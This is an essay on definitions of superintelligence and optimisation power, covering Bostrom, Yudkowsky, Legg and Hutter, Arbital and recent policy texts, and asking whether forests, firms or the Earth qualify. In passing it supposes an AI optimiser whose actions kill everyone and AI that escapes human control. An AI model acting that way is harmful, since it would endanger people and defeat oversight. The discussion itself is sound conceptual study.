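# Definitions of superintelligence and optimisation, and whether ecosystems or the Earth meet them

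## What the question is and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive fields. The word comes up mostly in forecasts about artificial intelligence. To an engineer, optimisation means improving a process or product against some measure, as when a factory makes more nails for the same cost. Writers on AI safety use the term more broadly, for anything that steers the future into a small set of the possible outcomes. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of agents and their goals), describes it in roughly this way in *Optimization*, and adds that researchers agree the concept is important but not on exactly what it is.

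Both terms describe what a system does, whatever it is made of. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explained in *Optimization* (2008) why such details can be left open. Suppose a critic says that an AI is mechanical and therefore not really intelligent, and the AI then produces a sequence of actions that kills everyone, including the critic. Yudkowsky concluded that a discussion of AI that could harm or benefit humanity needs only the notion of a powerful optimisation process. His example shows that the label "intelligent" is dispensable, but it gives less support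 to the claim that optimisation power is enough by itself to make something dangerous. Much of the later disagreement is about that claim.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also define intelligence by the work it does. They compare it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all count as engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent. That work consists of prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about one outcome rather than another). One of their examples of prediction is the stock market, which forecasts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual can.

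Nobody built the stock market to be a mind, and it has no body or program of its own apart from the people and machines that trade on it. Counting it as doing even part of the work of intelligence raises the question of where to stop. If a system is dangerous or intelligent because of what it brings about, and not because it is conscious or built from silicon, which existing systems qualify? In a talk that the Harvard Gazette reported in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl called corporations, democracies and religions superintelligences that surround us now. The same reasoning might extend to evolution, a rainforest or the planet.

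Someone whose definition includes rainforests can accept that result, but must then explain why rainforests do not worry us as a powerful AI might. Or they can take the result as a sign that the definition missed whatever made AI worrying, and narrow it. Dovetail takes roughly a middle course, counting a wide range of things as optimisation but only some of it as dangerous. It singles out agents, which in some sense try to bring about a change, unlike a ball rolling into a valley.

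### States, rankings and baselines

A state is a description of a system at one moment, and its state space is the set of all the states it could be in. For a chess game, the state space is every possible position of the pieces on the board. Most state spaces are enormous, and most of the states in them are useless. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has about 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a car of any kind.

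Whoever describes a system chooses how much detail to include. Position and velocity might be enough to describe a ball in a valley. Those two quantities can represent the effect of a push, but not of somebody filing the ball into a cube, which would stop it rolling. Claims about how well a system copes with disturbance therefore depend on which disturbances the description can represent.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. For example, a driver ranks a Corolla with working air conditioning above one with the same air-conditioning parts jumbled up. The ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another (a utility function adds that), and it doesn't have to exist in anyone's mind. Yudkowsky allows it to be implicit, which is how he can apply the idea to natural selection. But it can't contain loops. He points out that in biology one variant of a gene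 can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. A process that cycles like this isn't moving up any ranking.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* notes an obvious way to abuse this freedom to attribute preferences, which is to take any system and say that whatever it ended up doing was exactly what it was optimising for. Dovetail doesn't regard this as a serious threat to the concept, but it does expect a good definition to explain what has gone wrong. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) accepts talk of preferences only when it improves predictions. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin wants to come up heads" predicts nothing more than "the coin always comes up heads".

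A baseline distribution gives the probabilities that outcomes would have without any optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that reviews several proposed formulas, describes it as one's beliefs about what will happen if one does nothing or takes some default action. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default and someone achieves the second best, the default chance of doing at least that well was two in eight, or 1/4, so the result is mildly impressive. If the best outcome instead has a default probability of 0.6 and the second best 0.2, that chance is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the same achievement is roughly what would have happened anyway.

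Much of the difficulty is therefore in choosing the baseline, which is often far from obvious. One reader of the 2023 essay objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that estimating how likely the taco was by default in each place is more or less the whole problem the formula was supposed to solve. In principle, it would be easy to check this baseline for tacos. It is harder for a planet because there is no second Earth to leave undisturbed and observe.

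### Attractors, feedback and selection

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system settles into if left to itself. A swinging pendulum loses energy to friction and ends up hanging straight down. An attractor can also be a loop of states, like the steady swing of a pendulum clock, which resumes after a gentle nudge. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same final state, as the Santa Fe Institute explains in *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021). For a ball in a valley, the basin is every spot from which the ball would roll to the bottom. The ridge is the basin's edge, and a ball that starts beyond it rolls somewhere else or stays put.

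This vocabulary describes where a system goes, without any preference among states or any baseline. One can always construct a ranking afterwards by scoring states by how close they are to the attractor, which is one reason it is easy to mistake "the system tends towards this" for "the system is trying for this".

Feedback occurs when the result of a process acts back on the process. Negative feedback opposes a change. For example, a person who gets too hot sweats, and the evaporating sweat cools the skin. Positive feedback reinforces a change. When sea ice melts, the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight, warms up and melts more ice. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the direction of the effect, not to whether it is good or bad. Negative feedback does not guarantee stability, because a delayed correction can overshoot, as when someone turns a shower tap back and forth while waiting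 for the hot water to arrive.

Homeostasis means keeping a variable within a narrow range through feedback, as the human body keeps its core temperature near 37 °C by sweating and shivering. A ball at the bottom of a valley also returns after a small disturbance, but it needs no fuel to stay there, whereas the body has to keep burning food. If it stops, it drifts to the temperature of the room.

Natural selection needs three conditions. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that vary (inheritance), and those traits must cause some members to leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). On dark rock, for example, owls catch pale mice more easily than dark ones, so dark mice leave more young, the young inherit dark coats, and the population darkens over the generations. If coat colour came from diet rather than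 inheritance, the owls would still catch more pale mice, but the next generation would be no darker.

Yudkowsky imagines someone shaking a box of atoms and hoping that a rabbit falls out, which is extremely unlikely. Natural selection could produce rabbits because it retained chance mutations non-randomly, so that they accumulated over a few billion years.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

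We can make three different claims about a system: that it is the product of optimisation, that it optimises, and that it is superintelligent. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to distinguish the first two. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer looked through possible ways of doing so and picked a good one. It is the product of the designer's optimisation but does not optimise anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of most neural networks that classify images, which are optimised during training to make few errors but do not in general optimise anything themselves.

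When a system is both a product of optimisation and an optimiser, what it optimises for can differ from what it was optimised for. To a first approximation, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans plan and choose in pursuit of many other things, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and warn that the real story of evolution is more complicated. Here, the analogy only needs to show that knowing what shaped a system doesn't tell you what the system is aiming at, if anything.

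A powerful optimiser also need not be superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that Stockfish, a chess program, steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human can, but it can't do anything else, and superintelligence requires breadth. There is a better case that a superintelligence must optimise. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could not become superhumanly good at prediction without also steering, because good predictions depend on designing experiments, noticing when they go wrong and deciding what to think about next.

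These distinctions matter most for systems that nobody designed. A forest isn't necessarily a powerful optimiser just because evolution has been refining it for millions of years, since evolution did that work and the forest is the product. Even if the forest is a powerful optimiser, it isn't necessarily a superintelligence, because an optimiser can be powerful without having the breadth that superintelligence requires. Both claims might still be true of the forest, but each needs a separate argument.

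### Five test cases

Definitions this general are easiest to judge against particular systems. The following five range from a toy example to the whole planet.

- A ball in a valley. Put the ball down anywhere on the slopes and it rolls, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. Gravity and the shape of the ground are the whole mechanism.
- A thermostat, together with the heater it controls and the room. It switches the heater on when the temperature falls below a setting and off when the temperature rises above it, and a turn of the dial changes the setting.
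- A tree. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, pictures one in a sealed block of soil and air, growing from a seed towards its full size. It keeps growing if someone lops off a branch, and many species will sprout again from a stump.
- A corporation. It is a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts and outlive everyone who founded it. Its decisions pass through managers, employees and owners, who have aims of their own.
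- The Earth system, meaning all life on Earth together with the air, water and rock with which it interacts. According to the Gaia hypothesis, associated with the scientist James Lovelock, life and its surroundings together regulate conditions on the planet in ways generally favourable to life.

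## Superintelligence as outperforming humans in nearly every field

A definition of superintelligence that compares a system with people must specify which people, which tasks, and how much better the system has to be. Writers since the 1960s have specified these differently, usually with machines in mind. Their choices affect whether firms and forests qualify more than they affect whether machines do.

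### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good expected this to set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument relies only on the ability to design machines, so a machine that far surpassed everyone at this but couldn't understand a joke might start the same process without meeting his definition. Good wrote that the machines of his time were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people had the advantage in imagination.

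Bostrom's 1998 definition compares the system with the best human brains and weakens "all" to "practically every field". He includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a system that excelled at proving theorems but lacked social skills would not qualify. In *FAQ*, a set of answers posted online that August, Bostrom (1998) used nearly the same wording but wrote "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter than".

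Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* first defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The next chapter uses the term for intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and elsewhere AI that is smarter than humanity collectively.

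| Definition | Compared with | Fields | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Each person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014, earlier chapter | Humans, at no stated level | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Bostrom, 2014, later chapter | The best current human minds | Many very general cognitive domains | "Greatly outperform" |
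| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Every human; elsewhere, humanity as a whole | Almost every mental task | None stated |

Outperforming each person is much easier than outperforming everyone together. A machine that could do the work of ten of the best aircraft engineers would outperform every engineer alive, but a company with a thousand competent engineers might still finish an aircraft first. If the machine did as well in other fields, it would meet most of the definitions in the table, but not the one that compares it with humanity as a whole. That comparison seems closer to what people worry about when they imagine losing a conflict with an AI.

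### Bostrom's 2014 wording, word by word

The word "intellect" in Bostrom's definition matters most for things that nobody built as minds. Bostrom does not define intelligence separately, but in 1998 he excluded companies because they are not intellects. The EA Forum wiki entry *Superintelligence* instead uses "cognitive system", which can be a machine or a biological entity such as a genetically engineered human. A rainforest is more likely to count as a system than as an intellect, so the choice of noun can determine whether it qualifies before anyone compares abilities.

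Whatever noun a definition uses, the comparison is of *cognitive* performance. A volcano can move more rock in a day than a person could in a lifetime, but that has no bearing on whether it is superintelligent.

Bostrom attaches no number to "greatly exceeds". For minds that are merely faster than ours, he suggests that "much" faster means something like multiple orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he trusts readers to interpret this sensibly. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that one kind of mental work, prediction, can be scored objectively using logarithms. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the penalty is log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits. The penalty for a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance is 1 bit. Average penalties over many forecasts show how much better one forecaster is than another. Somebody still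 has to decide how many bits count as "greatly", and it's hard to think of a similar score for wisdom.

The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes narrow programs, such as the chess programs Stockfish and Deep Fritz (Bostrom's example). Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom's book, agreed that the definition should require many domains. Bostrom does allow narrower uses of the word if the field is named. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human minds in engineering and perhaps in nothing else.

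The word "virtually" allows for exceptions. In a footnote on speed, Bostrom says that a very fast system able to do everything a human can do except dance a mazurka should still count, because he is interested in abilities of economic or strategic significance. A careful person can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so nothing could meet a definition that required greatly outperforming humans in every domain. *The Power of Intelligence* uses the same game to show that some tasks leave little room to improve on humans, and argues that there are also limits in areas we care about, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain.

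Bostrom limits the domains "of interest" to complex cognitive tasks that are relevant to humans, though he says a zebrafish's intelligence is excellently adapted to its ecological needs. This limit is reasonable for forecasting what happens when something overtakes us at the things that gave us our dominant position, which is what he wanted the concept for, but it is a poor basis for concluding that zebrafish or forests do nothing clever. Someone sympathetic to ecosystems could also object that the test is unfair, because humans chose the tasks and left out things forests do, such as recycling nutrients.

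### Speed, quality and collective superintelligence

In the 1998 FAQ, Bostrom split superintelligence into a weak form, a human-like brain running faster, and a strong form that is also better in quality. He wrote that a dog's brain would not be equivalent to a human one however much it was sped up. He added that the line between weak and strong may not be clear-cut. The 2014 book renames these forms speed and quality superintelligence, and adds a collective form.

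A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the working structure of a scanned brain. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. It would gain less on tasks that required waiting for physical events. To an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, so Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects.

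A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality. We have no experience of one, so Bostrom argues from animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of them has complex structured language or much ability to plan far ahead. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, by contrast, have many of the distinctly human abilities. Bostrom infers that our achievements owe a lot to specific features of human brain architecture, since neither raw computing power nor large-scale cooperation seems to explain the difference. A quality superintelligence would surpass us in intelligence by at least as much as we surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

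Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across a wide range of general fields. He counts firms, academic communities and humankind as collective *intelligences*. They do best on problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on this chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

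Existing human groups can't be collective superintelligences, because a collective superintelligence must outperform all current systems, including those groups. Bostrom says that neither a 50% rise in world population nor a better format for academic conferences would be enough to create one. His example of a loosely integrated collective superintelligence is the civilisation of MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a genius like Newton or Einstein arises once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth's 7 quadrillion people would include 700,000 such geniuses at the same time. Bostrom thinks a more closely integrated collective might become a single mind and a quality superintelligence.

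A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted that genius scales like this. The commenter had used four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so total recognised output had hardly changed. The commenter suggested that scientists can't absorb most of what other scientists produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, suggested instead that the easy experiments come first, and said that each of their own had to be more complicated than the last. Both arguments are informal, and the first commenter did not post the underlying data. If either explanation is right, though, MegaEarth might get much less out of its 700,000 Einsteins than one would expect from their number.

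Bostrom sets the standard for collective superintelligence relative to performance in the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, and he accepts that on this basis alone one could regard present humanity as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. Humanity today also greatly outperforms any single person in most fields, which seems close to the general definition, but it doesn't meet the collective one. The high standard is useful because, if humanity already counted, the word would no longer distinguish the future change that the book is about. But when someone calls a group "superintelligent", we have to ask whether they are comparing it with a person or with every existing group.

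A collective superintelligence need not be wise. Bostrom imagines an organisation that can run most businesses and invent most technologies but gets a few big questions entirely wrong, grows explosively for a short time and collapses. It would still have been a collective superintelligence if its problem-solving ability were high enough.

Bostrom regards the three forms of superintelligence as equivalent in a practically relevant sense, because any of them could in time create the other two. He calls this having the same indirect reach. Their direct reach differs, since each is better suited to some tasks than the others.

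### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, replaced the list of human fields with a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate. As Muehlhauser (2012) recounts, they found that definitions of intelligence across the cognitive sciences converge on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Muehlhauser suggests calling this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, although Yudkowsky's measure of that name uses a different calculation. Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula is:

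Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

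Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 6 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. A generalist with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.278. A specialist with a perfect expected reward of 1 in the 6-bit environment and 0.4 in each of the others scores 0.4/4 + 0.4/8 + 1/64, or about 0.166. The 6-bit environment adds less than 0.02 to the specialist's score.

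The result depends on the reference computer. If a different computer needed 6 bits for the first environment and 2 for the last, the generalist would score about 0.138 and the specialist about 0.306. Switching between general-purpose computers can change program lengths only by a limited amount, but that amount can be large enough to reverse a ranking like this one. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The formula also includes no human threshold, so anyone using it to define superintelligence would have to specify how far above the best human an agent must score.

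The harder problem in applying the formula to systems that nobody designed as agents is identifying their observations, actions and rewards. These are easy to identify in a chess program. For a tree, one might treat light and moisture as observations and growth as action, but somebody still has to choose the reward, and a tree rewarded for staying where it is would get a nearly perfect score. The formula also sums over many environments, so one has to imagine the same agent in all of them. This is straightforward for software but much less clear for a forest, which makes a good part of its own environment.

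### Efficiency as a stricter threshold

Another way to compare a system with humans is to ask whether they can predict its mistakes. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict. The entry applies this separately to beliefs and strategies.

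An agent is *epistemically* efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Even a superintelligence might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if we could predict that it would overestimate the number by 10%, it could presumably follow the same reasoning and correct the error. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares. Prices can be badly wrong and then fall sharply, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in S&P 500 companies a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken.

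An agent is *instrumentally* efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best you can think of. Suppose someone predicts that such an agent, an AI that only wants paperclips, will follow a plan that makes a thousand, and you can see a plan that makes two thousand. You should then expect the AI not to follow the first plan. If it does, either your plan had a flaw you missed or its plan is better than it looked. You can't conclude that it will use your plan, since it may have found a better one.

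Chess is a small-scale example. Arbital advises an ordinary player to treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient, which means assuming that if a move looks like a blunder, the player has misunderstood the position. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17 without being at least as good at chess as it is, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. Efficiency relative to all humans is a stronger claim. According to the Arbital entry, chess programs had not reached that level when it was published, and an expert who thought a program had missed a better move might still be right.

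Share prices have no counterpart for choosing actions, because markets don't directly choose among plans. Nobody knows how to pay a market a hundred million dollars to design a nuclear power plant and be confident that the design will be at least as good as any a person could propose.

According to Arbital, an agent that is efficient in both senses, relative to all of humanity and across all domains, is "almost surely superintelligent". This test is stricter than Bostrom's definition in that an agent fails if humans can reliably spot its errors in even one domain. It is also more lenient, because the agent doesn't have to outperform humans by any margin. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient at the game despite being unable to greatly outperform anyone, so the test still works for tasks with no room to improve on human performance. The test can also be used to answer people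 who predict that a very capable AI will do something they can already see is foolish.

A commenter on the entry argued that the threshold is in the wrong place. People mostly talk about systems that are smarter than humans in *some* ways, the commenter said, and neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes much when a system becomes smarter in *every* way. The commenter considered efficiency sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. The reply was that efficiency is plausible to expect from enough cognitive power, and that the concept helps to separate superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. Both can be right, since efficiency may describe an extreme case well even if worry should start before a system reaches it.

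Another commenter tried to prove that every superintelligence must be efficient. The proof assumes that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and that it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. It concludes that humans can't predict an error that the superintelligence hasn't already removed. This is valid only if the second assumption holds for every task, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a superintelligence to have a few blind spots, some of which humans might notice.

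### Levels, laws and public statements

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), on artificial general intelligence, with other Google DeepMind researchers. The paper grades systems by percentile. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms every human. The scale applies to both narrow and general systems, so Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This definition is clearer than "greatly exceeds" about which humans a system must outperform. But it requires no margin over the best human, and a system could again outperform every individual without outperforming humanity as a whole.

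The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's wording. This description would need much more work before a regulator could enforce it, because the statement includes no list of tasks and no test.

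The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets a lower bar for ability. Its definition of "artificial superintelligence" requires a system only to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. Many researchers would call a machine that merely matches people "AGI". The system must also be able to operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. These extra conditions reflect the legislators' fears, which a comparison of performance alone would leave out. The bill excludes ecosystems because it covers only artificial intelligence.

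President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The commitments that the Associated Press reported involve internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet them without anyone first deciding which of its systems are superintelligent.

The choice of fields matters most when an AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose an AI greatly outperforms everyone at persuasion, programming and most other mental work, but experienced scientists still reject nearly all the research it produces on its own. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes scientific creativity, so this AI would not meet it. The performance condition in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill covers only "most" domains or tasks, so the AI could meet that condition.

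## Optimisation measured by how unlikely the outcome was

Comparing a system with people is of little use if the system never attempts human tasks. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation without this comparison, by how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been if nothing had been optimising.

The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from a preference ordering and a baseline distribution. First, rank the possible outcomes. Then add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened. Finally, take minus the logarithm, base 2, of that sum:

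OP(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Optimisation is measured in bits. Each extra bit halves the baseline probability, so 20 bits means hitting a target that had about a one in a million chance. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities get so small. For example, a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would be far too few to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

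The second best of eight equally likely outcomes is therefore worth 2 bits, because the default chance of doing at least that well is 1/4. If the baseline instead puts that chance at 0.8, the same outcome is worth about 0.32 bits. If the top two outcomes each have a default probability of 1 in 2,000, it is worth about 10 bits. The outcome and the ranking are the same in all three cases, so the difference in bits comes entirely from the baseline.

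One can score an action by averaging the bits over the outcomes it might produce. Even a process that does nothing then scores above zero, because good outcomes sometimes happen by chance and bad ones can't score below zero. With eight equally likely outcomes, chance alone averages about 1.09 bits, so a score of a bit or two is no sign of an optimiser.

Bits don't measure importance either. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows how it is set. If the two settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the right one takes only one bit of optimisation. Under the second law of thermodynamics, this must release at least one bit of entropy (roughly, disorder) somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. We count the result as an improvement because we care about the switch and not the photon. Yudkowsky argues that the second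 law would make optimisation impossible if our preferences didn't separate what we care about from everything else.

### When to posit an optimiser

Anyone can give a system a high score by choosing the ranking after seeing the outcome. A particular string of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>30</sup>, so if a hidden mind wanted exactly that string, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences, but that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

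Yudkowsky's answer is a test based on data compression. Suppose you are writing a message that describes everything a system does. Starting with the system's goal and how powerful it is makes sense if this shortens the rest of the message by more than it adds. For the 30 coin flips, specifying the string that the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits and saves only the 30 bits needed to list the flips. For a strong chess program, "it is trying to win and is very good at it" takes a few words and helps to predict the results of thousands of games.

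If you don't know a system's preferences, you have to use some of your evidence to infer them and some to infer how powerful the system is. The remaining evidence must then fit these inferences well enough to justify both. Yudkowsky thinks this usually works because most things we call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and because optimisers of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences.

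His second condition is that no better description does without goals. This rules out the coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" compresses the record just as well without mentioning goals. Talk of goals is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, would find it much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. After a billiards shot, by contrast, we normally can't predict where the balls will stop without working out everything that happens on the way.

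The second condition depends on who is predicting. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention the human's goals. Such a mind and a human psychologist could therefore disagree about whether to call someone an optimiser without either being wrong about any physical fact.

Even with a sensible ranking, a high score can be evidence against an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the calculation to a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would produce an outcome worth at least 100 bits. An outcome worth only 10 bits is then evidence that no optimiser was present, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. We also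 need to know how probable the outcome would be if an optimiser were at work.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a formal measure related to the prediction test. The user models a system as variables that affect one another, then chooses one as the decision and others as what the decision might be aimed at. The decision counts as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it accurately by assuming it serves a given utility function. The paper comes with software that applies this measure to small, fully specified models. To apply it to a forest, someone would first have to choose which variable is the decision, and most of the disagreement seems to be about that choice.

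### Why intelligence is more than bits

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Both adjectives exclude things that would count as intelligent if intelligence were measured by bits alone.

The "cross-domain" requirement excludes specialists. Yudkowsky notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a human who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. A tiger will chase you if you run and wait below if you climb a tree, but it has no defence against poisoned meat. An asteroid doesn't chase you, and it won't correct its course if someone pushes it away. If the rules had allowed it, Kasparov could have defeated Deep Blue by kicking it off the table, which would have taken far less optimisation than winning at chess. Deep Blue could not have anticipated or resisted this.

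Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* treats breadth as one of several separate ways to measure an optimiser's strength. Dovetail hypothesises that we could safely build very powerful optimisers if they optimised only within a limited domain. If so, we can't conclude that a system is dangerous from a very large number of bits alone.

The word "efficient" is there because a bit count ignores how much work the optimiser did. A commenter called Toby gave an example in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose the task is to output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbouring digits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a success counts as 9,999,999 bits. If the task is instead to output ten million digits that form a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file, far more strings qualify, so a success counts as fewer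 bits. But composing a song is much harder than writing the few lines of code that solve the first problem.

Yudkowsky replied that the first problem seems easy because we see the short program without apparent effort. He said it would be the harder of the two for someone who could only try random strings and learn whether each was right or wrong. He would treat human "impressiveness" as a more complicated notion built on top of optimisation power. Another commenter answered that if the tester gave a graded score instead, the first problem would again be much easier than the song. I think Toby's example shows, as he intended, that how rare a solution is differs from how hard it is to find, which depends on who is searching and what feedback they get.

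Yudkowsky's first suggestion for including effort, as summarised in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), was to divide optimisation power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this made little sense and preferred a production function, which economists use to relate output to each input separately. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was very naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but the second hits a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice as many calculations, and is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, which ranks minds by how well they do with the same resources and leaves some pairs unranked.

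He did not think market prices would solve the problem of adding up different resources. Somebody has to set the prices, and if a society's hedge funds are stupid, its prices will be bad. We also can't take an economy's prices for granted when we are measuring how smart that economy is.

Hanson raised another objection in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that would otherwise be unlikely. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* makes a similar point about politics. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. This explains his power without assuming that his brain is the best optimiser on Earth.

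The requirement of efficiency is a reasonable reply to Hanson if we can say what counts as a resource. Money and computing time are fairly easy to count, but trust and authority aren't. The reply also matters less if we are worried about danger, since an opponent with mediocre judgement and an enormous army can still defeat us. But requiring efficiency does mean that a forest that has used centuries of sunlight could have a huge score without being at all clever.

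### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this approach is mistaken because it looks only at effects. He objected to any definition under which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. He described two things that meet this condition but don't seem to be optimisers.

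Filan's first example is the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues later used. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill. If an open bottle had one chance in a thousand of still being full after a year, keeping the water in would count as about 10 bits of optimisation. Filan acknowledged that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap through the prediction test, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than anything involving goals. But he was uneasy about this, because a program that optimises badly, in complicated ways that we can easily predict from its code, should surely still count as an optimiser.

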